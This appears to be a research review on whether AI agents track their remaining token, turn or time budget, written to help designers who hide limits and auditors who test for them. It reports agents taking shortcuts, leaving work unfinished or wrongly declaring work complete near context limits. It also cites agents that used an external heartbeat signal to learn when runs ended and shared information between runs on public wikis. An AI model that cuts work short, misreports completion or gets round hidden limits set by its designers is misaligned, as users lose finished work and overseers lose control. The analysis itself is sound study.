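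Adding this direction made the reasoning longer and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter, while the final answer stayed about the same length. Shorter reasoning generally reduced accuracy. Sheng and colleagues found that, among the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, adding or subtracting the direction mainly changed the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Adding it made that marker less likely.

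They interpret this as the model planning how long to reason. However, changing the chance of stopping can change the length without the model having any number of tokens in mind. Suppose a model ends its reasoning with probability p after each token. The expected length is then 1/p:

p = 0.001 gives 1,000 tokens

p = 0.0005 gives 2,000 tokens

Steering that halves p doubles the expected length, even though this model has no plan and no count of tokens. A probe that read p at the start could also predict the length of the reasoning. Real models are more complicated, since they tend to stop when they have an answer. Still, steering the length is not good evidence that a model contains an estimate of the tokens left.

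The direction may also represent difficulty, since Sheng and colleagues used difficulty to construct it. They report that their length probe responds positively to the direction, but a length probe would learn to respond to difficulty because harder problems need longer answers. The evidence would be more convincing if the probe could predict length among problems of equal difficulty.

As Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge, even if steering acted only on a length estimate, it would not prove that the model uses that estimate in normal operation.

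### Progress through a reasoning trace

Other researchers probe for t/T, the fraction of the reasoning completed. This differs from the number of tokens left, since a model that is halfway through might have 500 or 8,000 tokens to go.

*Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) trained a linear probe on the last layer of two reasoning models to predict this fraction, and used the predictions to draw a progress bar. Smoothing the predictions over time and replacing the linear probe with a small recurrent network each made the bar more accurate. The recurrent network's accuracy is weaker evidence about what the model represents, because a network that reads the activations in sequence can count the tokens itself.

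Eisenstadt and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activations to make the model act as if it were further along. In one example, this led a model to finish a seating problem correctly in 806 tokens, when it had otherwise spent more than 2,048 checking and rechecking its work. They take such results as evidence that models track their progress and use it to regulate their reasoning.

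The steering effect has a simpler possible explanation. The last layer feeds almost directly into the scores for the next token, so adding a fixed vector there raises some tokens' scores and lowers others' at every step. Models write phrases such as "Final Answer" late in a reasoning trace, so a direction that separates late tokens from early ones would probably favour those phrases, and a model that is more likely to write them will finish sooner. Intervening in an earlier layer would better test whether later computations use the estimate.

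Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2026), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, are more cautious about what such a probe measures. They had three small models each answer about 25,000 maths questions once, and divided every reasoning trace into ten equal parts. They then trained linear probes to predict which tenth a token came from, using only that token's activations. The training traces were at most 16,000 tokens long, and the longer ones were kept for a separate test. The table gives the results for probes in the middle layers, with the average error in tenths of the trace.

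| Model | Correct tenth, up to 16,000 tokens | Correct tenth, longer traces | Average error, up to 16,000 tokens | Average error, longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% | 1.57 | 2.95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| Always guessing the fifth tenth | 10% | 10% | 2.50 | 2.50 |

On traces of ordinary length, the probes do much better than chance, and their wrong guesses are usually close. On longer traces, the Qwen3-4B probe's accuracy falls from 35.9% to 21.2%. The DeepScaleR probe still picks the correct tenth slightly more often than chance, but its average error is larger than that of a constant guess.

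Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that a probe like this may be combining the token's position with a typical trace length. If most traces run to about 8,000 tokens, token 4,000 is usually near the middle, and a probe can learn this without any information about how the maths is going. On a 32,000-token trace, the same token is only an eighth of the way through. A probe that relied on position would therefore overestimate progress on long traces, which would explain at least part of the fall in accuracy. Another possible reason is that activations beyond token 16,000 differ from those the probe was trained on, which all came from earlier positions.

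To test how well position alone predicts progress through a trace, they divided each token's position by the average trace length in the same test set. On Qwen3-0.6B's traces of ordinary length, this baseline was off by 23.7 percentage points, while the best of six probes was off by 19.2 and the worst by 30.1. On DeepScaleR's longer traces, the baseline was slightly better than the best probe, at 31.7 points against 32.0, though there were only 36 such traces. The baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses the average length of the traces it is tested on. Still, a probe that can't clearly beat it is weak evidence that the model represents how close it is to a solution.

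Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained the models to print a percentage as they reasoned, then tested them on logic puzzles instead of maths. One version of Qwen3-0.6B was off by 24 points on average. Dividing the token's position by the median trace length for that type of puzzle gave an error of less than 1 point, so the traces must have been almost identical in length. The researchers attribute this to regularities in the structure of the traces. Another possible explanation is that most traces hit a fixed cap on length, which would make the token count an almost perfect guide to progress. The model's near-zero accuracy on these puzzles fits that explanation.

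### How ambiguous the label is

Some of a probe's error is unavoidable because the length of the reasoning isn't settled yet. Suppose a model has written 4,000 tokens. It is 50% of the way through if it goes on to write another 4,000, but 25% if it writes another 12,000. Both continuations start from the same text and activations, so no probe could get both right.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues measured this ambiguity by resampling. They took 500 maths traces from each model, cut each trace at six points, and had the model continue eight times from each cut, giving 24,000 continuations per model. For each continuation, they calculated what fraction of the reasoning was complete at the cut, and then how far these fractions were from their average.

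The typical deviation was 2.7 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and about 6 for the two smaller models. The best progress predictor trained in the study, a version of Qwen3-4B that prints its progress, was off by 16.1 points on maths problems, so random variation accounts for only a small part of its error. The true deviation is probably a little larger than reported, because each continuation is included in the average it is compared with. When Merzouk and colleagues did the same in their own resampling test, the spread was 30.0 tokens instead of 34.8.

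This method is useful for any probe whose target depends on the agent's future choices. A probe for an imposed limit doesn't need it if the designer draws the limit at random, because the designer can calculate the smallest possible error from the rule for drawing it. With a constant hazard of 0.01, for example, that error is 69 steps.

### Planned length, stated length and length so far

Asking a model to estimate the length of its answer would take less work than probing it. *Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods. The probes predicted the answer's length from the activations at the end of the prompt, and for chat models these predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer, so this result is evidence that the information is easy to extract, but not necessarily that it is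 represented linearly.

The researchers then had the models estimate the length of their answers in tokens before answering. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, gave estimates almost unrelated to the actual lengths, even after seeing examples. Most chat models did only slightly better, and all of them did much worse than the probes.

This comparison is a little unfair to the models. People rarely measure text in tokens, so a model may have no good way to convert a rough sense of length into tokens. Dong and colleagues also compared the estimates with answers from a separate run that didn't ask for one, and asking could have changed the answer's length. But the gap is large enough that researchers should not rely on self-reports to test horizon concealment. An agent may still carry information about when its episode will end even if it can't state it. The same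 caution applies to the budget estimates that agents give during a task.

A probe for total length can also measure different things at different tokens. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow instructions about length, such as a request for 300 words. They then fitted linear probes for the length of the finished answer at the first and last tokens the model wrote. That length is equal to the length remaining at the first token and the length already written at the last.

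In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe on the last token worked from about the second of the model's 28 layers, while the probe on the first token was close to useless in the early layers and improved sharply around layer 10. It's not surprising that the length so far is available early, since Chi and colleagues found strong information about position even in an untrained transformer. Estimating the length to come seems to need more processing.

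However, the prompts in this test stated a target of between 128 and 512 words, so the probe on the first token may have been detecting the requested length. The test also used only 100 prompts, which is few for a probe with thousands of inputs. The contrast between the layers is still useful for diagnosis: if a probe for an agent's remaining steps already works in the first few layers, it is more likely to be detecting elapsed time.

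In the same experiments, the models also practised counting the words in their own answers. When this was the only training, it barely changed how well they followed length instructions. In the two examples that Zhang and colleagues single out, scores on a 100-point scale went from 46.0 to 46.8 and from 40.9 to 40.7. But when the researchers then rewarded the models for hitting the target length, those that had practised counting ended up 3.9 points ahead of those that had not. A model can apparently learn to count its words without using the count to control its length, then start using it once there is a reward for doing so. For an agent with a hidden horizon, a step count that looks harmless early in training may therefore become harmful later.

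### The answers that hit the limit

The probes in these experiments predict when a model will choose to stop, whereas horizon concealment concerns a limit imposed on the model. The usual way of preparing the data also removes the runs in which such a limit had an effect.

Merzouk and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens to save computing time and discarded those that reached the cap. For Llama, this removed less than 0.5% of the answers on GSM8K and the counting tasks, about 15% on MATH, and 31% to 37.5% on OpenThoughts-1k. Dong and colleagues excluded answers that were incomplete or longer than 1,000 tokens, and Eisenstadt and colleagues used only reasoning that ended successfully.

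Discarding these answers makes sense if the goal is to predict where a model will stop by itself, but it removes data needed to study hidden limits. For example, if a model is writing a 3,000-token solution and will be cut off at 1,024, a researcher would want to know whether anything inside the model changes around token 900. Merzouk and colleagues say that their results don't address whether a model can tell that it will overrun.

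The filter can also make a probe look better than it is. With every answer longer than 1,024 tokens removed, an answer that has reached token 1,000 has at most 24 tokens left, so the probe can learn from the filter alone that a high token count means the end is near. The effect must be tiny on GSM8K, where so few answers were removed, but it could be substantial on OpenThoughts-1k, where about a third were. Fitting a baseline that uses only the token count to the same filtered data would show how large the effect is.

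Relabelling the existing data with the distance to the cutoff, 1,024 − t, wouldn't solve the problem, because the cutoff never changes and the label is just the token count subtracted from a constant. The models also had no way to learn about the cutoff, since the researchers introduced it only when collecting the data. To test whether a model represents an imposed limit, researchers would need one trained under limits that varied between runs.

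A probe for self-chosen length could still help with such a model by detecting how the limits changed the answer lengths it tends to choose. Suppose designers train a model under a hidden cap of 4,000 tokens, and on hard problems the length the probe predicts at the end of the prompt falls from 6,000 tokens before training to 3,500 afterwards. The model may have learned to plan answers that fit under the cap, even if it does not represent the cap itself, or it may just have become more efficient. Training a second copy under a cap of 8,000 tokens would help distinguish these explanations, because greater efficiency should shorten the planned answers in both copies, while an effect of the cap should be much weaker in the second.

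## Coding agents that wrap up too early

Probes of answer length can predict when a model will stop, but those experiments did not test whether expecting a limit makes it stop sooner. Some evidence comes from the company Cognition, which rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that as the model approached the end of its context window, it summarised its progress and committed to fixes more quickly to finish tasks. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left work unfinished even when it had plenty of room. Cognition called this behaviour *context anxiety*, a term that doesn't imply the model feels anything.

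The model also saved summaries to files without being asked, especially near the end of its context window, and in some runs it used more tokens on summaries than on the problem. It ran many commands in parallel early in a session but became more cautious near the limit. These changes aren't all faults, since saving notes is a sensible way to prepare for being cut off. But they could all be endgame effects, and a researcher could count them.

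Cognition first tried to fix the problem with instructions. A prompt at the start of the conversation wasn't enough, so the engineers had to add a reminder at the end. They then turned on a test version of the model's context window that held 1 million tokens, but limited use to 200,000. With this change, the model behaved normally.

### What the model was told

This trick could work because, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, the company's servers give Sonnet 4.5 its total token budget at the start of a conversation. After each tool call, such as running a command, they also give it the number of tokens used and remaining. The total is normally 200,000 tokens, or 1 million with the larger window. Cognition had therefore changed the total given to the model without changing the point at which it would stop using the window.

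| Tokens used | Stated tokens left, standard window | Stated tokens left, larger window | Tokens left before 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 165,000 | 965,000 | 165,000 |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 850,000 | 50,000 |
| 190,000 | 10,000 | 810,000 | 10,000 |

This works as an informal experiment. When the model has used the same number of tokens in both conditions, the conversation is equally long and the true limit is equally close. Only the stated limit differs, so the early wrap-up must have depended on what the model was told, unless the larger window also changed something else about how the model ran. The main weakness is that Cognition doesn't report how often the model wrapped up early before the change or how many sessions the engineers checked afterwards.

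The trick also made the model's information less accurate. The model hurried when the standard window gave it a correct countdown, but worked normally when the larger window gave it a countdown that was 800,000 tokens too high. A wrong estimate of the time left can therefore change how a model behaves, for better or worse.

Cognition also reports that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise. This is puzzling because the model received the correct number after every tool call. The errors may have arisen between updates, when the model had no current count. The estimates may have been precise because the countdown gave exact figures and the model copied that format. It's hard to say more without knowing how Cognition obtained the estimates.

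The countdown is an example of horizon leakage for a designer who wants to hide the limit. Anthropic explains that its servers insert these messages automatically and developers never send them. Even if the designer removed every mention of a limit from the prompt and the harness, Sonnet 4.5 would still receive the countdown. An audit should therefore cover everything the model receives, including text the provider adds. As of October 2026, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 also received the countdown, while newer models such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 did not.

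Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that one of the company's own agents also wrapped up prematurely as the context limit approached when it ran on Sonnet 4.5, but stopped doing so after engineers switched it to Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 may simply be better at judging when to stop. However, the documentation doesn't list it among the models that receive the automatic countdown, so the missing countdown could also explain the difference.

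The behavior of a later model, Claude Fable 5, gives some support to the second explanation. In very long sessions, it occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to hand over its work, or does less than it should. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says this happens most often when the harness shows the model how many tokens remain, and advises developers not to show that count.

### Giving up on the Tower of Hanoi

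In *Lost in Context* (2026), Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues at MIT tried to measure context anxiety in a more controlled setting. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so the required length of the answer is known exactly, from 3 moves for two disks to 4,095 for twelve. They analysed 1,585 runs.

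Other language models acted as judges, reading each run's reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. A failure counted as anxiety-driven if the model gave up while making such a statement, and as a lack of capability if the model tried to solve the puzzle and got it wrong.

| Model | Share of failures classed as anxiety-driven | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% |
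| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% |

Sonnet 3.7 gave up most often, even though Anthropic introduced the countdown with later models. Sonnet 4.5, which Cognition had trouble with, seldom gave up. The two studies probably measured different things. Cognition saw a model hurry near the end of a long session, while the MIT researchers saw models decide that a single answer was too long to write.

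Sometimes that decision may have been correct. Igbinedion and colleagues chose the puzzles so that every solution would fit within the models' output limits, but their own figures suggest that the largest ones did not fit for Claude. They estimate that Claude models need about 25 tokens per move, so twelve disks would take

4,095 × 25 ≈ 102,000 tokens

and the limit was 64,000. Twelve-disk puzzles account for about a third of Sonnet 3.7's failures, and it refused nearly all of the hardest puzzles. Nearly half of its anxiety-driven failures could therefore be accurate judgements about the limit. The figures aren't entirely consistent, though, because Sonnet 4.5 reportedly solved 2% of the twelve-disk puzzles.

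The judges also made many mistakes. In a sample of 50 runs, they flagged 21% of the runs that human annotators had found free of such statements and missed 20% of the runs that the annotators had flagged. These errors make the differences between the models at the bottom of the table hard to interpret, but the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 is probably too large to result from them.

#### Estimates made after the answer

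Igbinedion and colleagues think that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. Models that expressed concern about length overestimated the tokens by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. But the researchers collected these estimates after the model had finished, by showing it its own solution and asking it to count the tokens, excluding the reasoning. This measures how well a model counts tokens in existing text, which may have little to do with how many it expected to need when it decided to give up.

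The difference could arise even without any link to expectations. If a model guesses 2,000 tokens for every solution it sees, it will overestimate a 1,600-token solution by 25% and underestimate a 2,500-token one by 20%. Runs in which the model gave up would tend to have shorter answers, and therefore overestimates. A better test would be to get the model's estimate before it starts and check whether that estimate predicts giving up among puzzles of the same size.

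#### The cost of giving up

For the same model and number of disks, runs with statements about length were 15.3 percentage points less accurate than runs without them. Part of this gap is true by definition, because a model that gives up can't get the answer right. It would be more useful to know how many of those runs would have succeeded if the model had kept going.

Correct answers that came with such statements also used 2,323 (54%) more tokens. Igbinedion and colleagues take this as evidence that concern about limits makes models less efficient. An equally plausible explanation is that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention length. On a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, correct answers with these statements were shorter. The loss of accuracy appeared on both tasks, so it is the more reliable finding.

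The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on reasoning that led to correct answers and showed no concern about length. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers. With seven disks, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 0.63 to 0.34, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, so most of those runs would evidently have failed even without the anxiety. With five disks, the rate fell from 0.28 to 0.12 and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, a gain of two puzzles if the test had 30.

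The researchers also trained a copy on all correct reasoning, including reasoning that expressed concern. Its accuracy with five disks fell to 46.7%, so the filtering seems to have mattered. On small grids, which neither copy had trained on, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30.0% with filtering and to 23.3% without it. Most of that improvement therefore came from training on correct reasoning in general.

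Since the filter removed statements about length, the model may partly have learned not to make them. But its failed attempts also became longer, up to about 38,000 tokens, which suggests that it did keep trying for longer. This is good evidence that training can change how readily a model gives up, but much weaker evidence that the training corrected an estimate of the tokens needed.

### Other reasons for stopping early

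Several explanations of early stopping are plausible, and more than one may apply to the same agent.

Many harnesses use *compaction*, the automatic summarising that lets an agent continue past its context limit. An agent trained mostly without compaction would have learned that a full context window ends the run and that unfinished work gets little or no reward. It might then keep rushing to finish even when a full window no longer ends the run. This explanation is consistent with the agent having a horizon estimate, because it describes how that estimate could become misleading.

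An agent that stops only because it expects the run to end when its context window fills should continue once it learns about compaction. In 2025, Anthropic recommended that developers tell Claude about compaction, since it might otherwise wrap up as it approached the limit. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still included this advice in October 2026. However, Anthropic found that compaction alone did not stop Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early. Its engineers had to clear the window completely and start a new agent with notes from the previous one.

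The agent might instead be avoiding compaction, because summaries lose information. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5's own notes sometimes left out important details of the task. An agent that had learned this would try to finish before the next summary, even with a large total budget left. Researchers could test this by moving the compaction point from 150,000 tokens to 100,000, telling the agent about the change, and keeping the total budget the same. If the agent stops about 50,000 tokens sooner, it is probably avoiding compaction.

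**A single mistaken decision.** An agent has many opportunities to decide that it has finished, and it only has to be wrong once. Suppose it makes this decision 100 times during a task, with a 1% chance each time of wrongly concluding that the work is done. The chance that it stops early is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Doing a little unnecessary work is much harder to notice than stopping too early, because the run continues. If early stops are random errors, the chance of stopping is the same at each decision, however much budget is left. If agents are instead acting on an estimate of the time left, that chance should rise as they get closer to the limit they expect. To test this, researchers would have to compare runs that had made similar progress, because agents stop more often when the work is nearly complete. They should also look for agents that keep working long after they have finished.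 If nearly all the mistakes are early stops, random error is probably not the whole explanation.

**Declining quality in long contexts.** Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the context fills up, which it calls *context rot*. An agent that has forgotten some of its instructions may mistakenly believe it has finished. Researchers can test this by copying the conversation when the agent stops and asking the copy which parts of the task remain. If it lists them correctly, the agent probably didn't stop because it forgot them. Cognition's trick is also evidence against this explanation for Sonnet 4.5, because it enlarged the context window without shortening the conversation.

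**Learned brevity.** Developers often penalise length during training to save time and money. The penalty may suit short training tasks but be too strong for a long project in which the user wants every small improvement. The agent could then learn to stop whenever progress slows, even if it has used only 30,000 of a million tokens. To test this, researchers could vary how recently the agent made progress while keeping the token count and the stated budget the same. If learned brevity is the cause, the agent should stop sooner after several failed attempts than after a recent success. An agent pacing itself against a deadline might also give up on unproductive work, but it should do so more readily when the deadline is close.

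Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't receive the automatic countdown, yet it sometimes ends its turn before finishing the work. It may announce the next step without taking it, or ask permission for something the user has already requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* gives a long instruction to prevent this and reports that much of the effect comes from the opening sentence, which tells the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer. This suggests that the model often stops because it expects a reply, although the full instruction also tells it not to treat a long session as a reason to stop.

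Agents that work in sequence often leave notes for one another. If one of them writes that the project is complete when only its own part is, later agents may accept this and stop. Deleting the note and rerunning a later agent that stopped, from the same point, would show whether the note caused it to stop.

### Separating the explanations

Two changes to a run would help distinguish most of these explanations. The first repeats Cognition's trick by raising the stated budget while leaving the conversation unchanged. The second adds irrelevant text to the conversation and raises the stated budget by the same number of tokens, so the agent has used more tokens but the stated number remaining is the same. The table shows when the agent should stop under each explanation, compared with an unchanged run.

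| Reason for stopping early | Higher stated budget | Irrelevant text added |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate based on the stated budget | Later | No change |
| Estimate based on the agent's own count and a limit learned in training | No change | Sooner |
| Avoiding compaction | No change | Sooner |
| A single mistaken decision | No change | No change |
| Declining quality in long contexts | No change | Sooner |
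| Learned brevity | No change | Perhaps sooner |
| Waiting for the user, or a misleading note | No change | No change |

Cognition's result fits the first row. The second row is more relevant to horizon concealment, because an agent with a hidden horizon has no stated budget to read, but its explanation makes the same predictions as declining quality. Training two copies of the agent with different context limits would help tell them apart. If the copy trained with a 100,000-token limit hurries at around 90,000 tokens and the copy trained with a 200,000-token limit hurries at around 190,000, the difference must come from something they learned about the limit. Declining quality should affect both at about the same length.

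Researchers can now vary the stated budget without Cognition's workaround. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an optional countdown for many recent models, including Fable 5.2. The budget is advisory, so changing it doesn't change the hard limits. A developer can also set a new value partway through a conversation. A researcher could copy a session at 150,000 tokens, tell one copy that it has 30,000 left and the other that it has 800,000, and compare what they do next. Anthropic intends the countdown to make the model finish gracefully, so this comparison would be a positive control for measures of wrapping up.

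### Activations when tokens run low

There is also some evidence about what happens inside Sonnet 4.5 when its token budget runs down. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the model's activations that correspond to emotions. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded its activations as it processed those stories. In an example Anthropic gives from a long coding session, the direction for "desperate" became active when the model noticed that it was using up its budget.

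According to The Decoder, these emotion-like representations can also push the model towards coding shortcuts under pressure. Together, the two findings suggest a possible mechanism for context anxiety, in which a shrinking budget activates the direction for desperation, which makes shortcuts more likely. But only one example supports the first step, and the pressure that led to shortcuts may not have come from a token limit.

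The direction may also respond to the topic of running out rather than to the number of tokens left. Sofroniew and colleagues built it from stories about desperate characters, and a passage about a nearly exhausted budget resembles such a story. To separate the two, researchers could change only the countdown in a fixed conversation, from 50,000 tokens to 850,000, and measure the direction's activation before the model writes anything about its budget. If the activation falls, they could suppress the direction in the 50,000-token version and check whether the agent still rushes. If it stops rushing, that would be good evidence that the direction helps cause early wrap-up when the budget is low. The direction might still represent only rough urgency, with no estimate of the tokens left.

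## What changes when an agent is told how much is left

Outside researchers can tell an agent how much time it has left and see whether it behaves differently. They can't suppress a direction in Sonnet 4.5 because they have no access to its activations. An agent that already tracks its remaining time and acts on it should change little when told, so a large change may mean the agent lacked the information.

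### Negotiating against a deadline

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) ran this comparison on pairs of language-model agents negotiating a job offer. A hiring manager and a candidate had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on seven issues, such as salary and start date. Neither agent had a clock. Both knew the total time at the start, and in half of the negotiations they also saw the seconds left at each turn.

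The uninformed agents could still have made a fair estimate of the time left. The simulation timed each message as if it were spoken at 150 words per minute, and the agents knew this. The main model, GPT-5.1-chat-latest, wrote about 93 words per message, which counted as 37 seconds. The uninformed agents wrote an average of 627 words per negotiation, or about 251 seconds of speech, and the average limit was 300 seconds. The model spent most of the remaining time generating text, and the agents couldn't see how long that took.

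The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, with 100 negotiations per cell.

| Time limit | Agents know only the total | Agents also see the seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |

The countdown raised the number of deals from 12 to 97 out of 300. It hardly changed what the agents offered, but it raised the odds of accepting an offer more than sixfold. Agents without the countdown had let good deals go. Their last offers were worth about 19,500 points to the two sides combined, compared with 9,000 for their alternatives to a deal.

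The model can reach a deal in a short conversation, so conversation length doesn't explain the uninformed agents' failures to reach one. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages, 98% to 100% of negotiations ended in a deal. The uninformed agents with a time limit exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so they usually had enough messages to reach a deal.

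### Information or a reminder

A countdown shows an agent how much time is left, but it also repeatedly reminds the agent that there is a deadline. To separate these two effects, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a fixed message at every turn, saying that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency. The message didn't state how much time was left, yet agents made more deals with it than with the countdown.

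In May 2026 they added two more conditions. In one, the agents saw the original total time again at every turn. In the other, their instructions told them to estimate the elapsed time from the number of words exchanged, subtract it from the total, and choose a strategy accordingly. Each deal rate in the table comes from 300 negotiations, and each row has its own baselines because results drifted between batches.

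| Model | Added condition | Total stated once | With the added condition | Seconds left at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Total repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Total repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Total repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Agent tracks time | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Agent tracks time | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
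| GPT-5-mini | Agent tracks time | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Repeating the total helped two of the models a little but did not help GPT-5-mini. Forgetting the deadline therefore does not fully explain the uninformed agents' problem.

The most informative result is that GPT-5.1-chat-latest, in the tracking condition, did better with its own estimate than with the true number of seconds. It could evidently get enough information from the conversation and the speech rule, but didn't use it until the instructions told it to. The countdown's large effect on this model is therefore not good evidence that the model lacked the information. However, the instruction to choose a strategy based on the time left may also have worked as a reminder, like the urgency message.

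Tracking time did not help GPT-5-mini. When the researchers stopped counting speaking time against the limit, its uninformed agents reached a deal in at least 95% of negotiations at every time limit, but agents told to track time did so in only 21% to 60%. The calculation may have used up real time, since this model already wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning per message.

If telling an agent "ten steps left" changes its behaviour a lot, an auditor could easily conclude that the horizon had been hidden from the agent. That conclusion may be wrong, because the agent may have already worked out that ten steps remained but kept working normally until a message mentioned the deadline. To check for this, the auditor could also tell other copies of the agent a false number in the same words, such as "eighty steps left". If they react in the same way, the reminder matters more than the number.

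The same problem affects tests that limit tool calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave a coding agent at most 50 calls for each of 500 software issues. It fixed 36.8% of them without a tracker and 55.4% with a tracker that displayed the calls used and remaining. Both versions made about 46 calls per issue, so the agent with the tracker used its calls better. Without the tracker, the agent needed a limit of 60 calls to reach 53.2%. But the tracker's prompt also advised the agent on how to use its calls, for example by exploring broadly while most remained and narrowing down when few were left, so some of the gain may have come from that advice.

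### When telling an agent changes little

A small effect can also mislead. Sehgal and colleagues repeated the main comparison without the charge for speech and with shorter time limits:

| Time limit | Agents know only the total | Agents also see the seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 0% | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 1% | 84% |
| 60 seconds | 83% | 96% |
| 120 seconds or more | about 100% | about 100% |

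The test is only useful at time limits where knowing the time left could make a difference. Fifteen seconds was too short for almost any deal, and 120 seconds was so long that tracking time didn't matter. A researcher who tested only those two limits might have wrongly concluded that the agents already tracked time.

Some models showed no effect in the main experiment either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off never reached a deal with or without the countdown, so its results can't be used to tell whether it tracked time. Qwen3-8B without reasoning reached a deal in 31.3% of negotiations without the countdown and 31.7% with it. Its deal rate had room to rise, so it may have been tracking time already or may have ignored the number. Five of the ten model configurations showed a statistically significant improvement.

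Some evidence suggests that models ignore information about time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether agents call a tool again when their earlier information may be out of date. The models already saw timestamps, and the researchers added the elapsed time in words, such as "2 minutes passed". For most models, this brought their decisions no closer to human preferences, and for the rest the gain was at most 4%.

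### Why seconds are harder than turns or tokens

An agent can count turns from its own transcript, and even an untrained transformer carries information about token position. But text alone doesn't show how much time has passed. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, and the model can't detect which one it is running on.

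Models that aren't given timestamps estimate elapsed seconds badly, even after finishing a task. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8. A smaller model, OLMo3-7B, estimated 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, but this was probably luck, because its estimates were no higher for longer tasks. Researchers should therefore check whether an agent's estimates rise with the true values, as well as whether they are right on average.

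Newer agents estimate elapsed time much better when they can see timestamps or other time cues. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long their finished runs had taken. With the full session, GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed the time cues, this rose to 5.38, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were off by a factor of about 2.6. Part of the increase may have come from also removing the models' hidden reasoning, which would have indicated how long they had been thinking. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from science questions, where an agent has little to do except think.

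In a separate test, Fable 5.1 could check a clock and was told to work on a hard question for 75 seconds. It thought for ten minutes before checking the clock, started counting from then, and answered after 15 minutes.

A limit in seconds is therefore easier to hide than a limit in turns, as long as the designer removes clocks, timestamps and logged durations. But agents may look for the information elsewhere. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation by Von Arx and colleagues (2026) into agents that apparently came from internal OpenAI runs. These agents used an external "heartbeat" signal to learn when their runs would end, and shared information between runs on public wikis.

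### Asking the agent for an estimate

Researchers can also just ask an agent how much it has left. In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues first recorded complete runs. They then replayed each run up to every turn except the last and asked the same model whether it could still finish within the budget. The model had to answer "impossible" or give a range for the number of tokens it still needed. On runs that succeeded, the score for a range from L to H was

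score = 1 − (H − L) / R, if the true number R lies in the range

score = 0, if R lies outside it, if the range is wider than R, or if the model answered "impossible"

If the run needs another 1,000 tokens, a range of 900 to 1,200 scores 0.7. A range of 600 to 1,600 contains the right answer but scores 0 because it is too wide to be useful.

For the yes-or-no part, they used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "impossible" answers that were right with the share of impossible cases it caught. They calculated the same score for "feasible" and averaged the two. These are the results on real software issues:

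| Model | Issues fixed | Feasibility F1 | Ranges containing the true number | Average range score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 51.1% | 30.3% | 0.160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 0.130 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 58.2% | 23.2% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 40.2% | 44.3% | 0.115 |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 35.1% | 6.5% | 0.021 |

GPT-5.2's ranges contained the true number most often, but Opus scored higher because its ranges were narrower. Gemini was best at judging whether it could finish.

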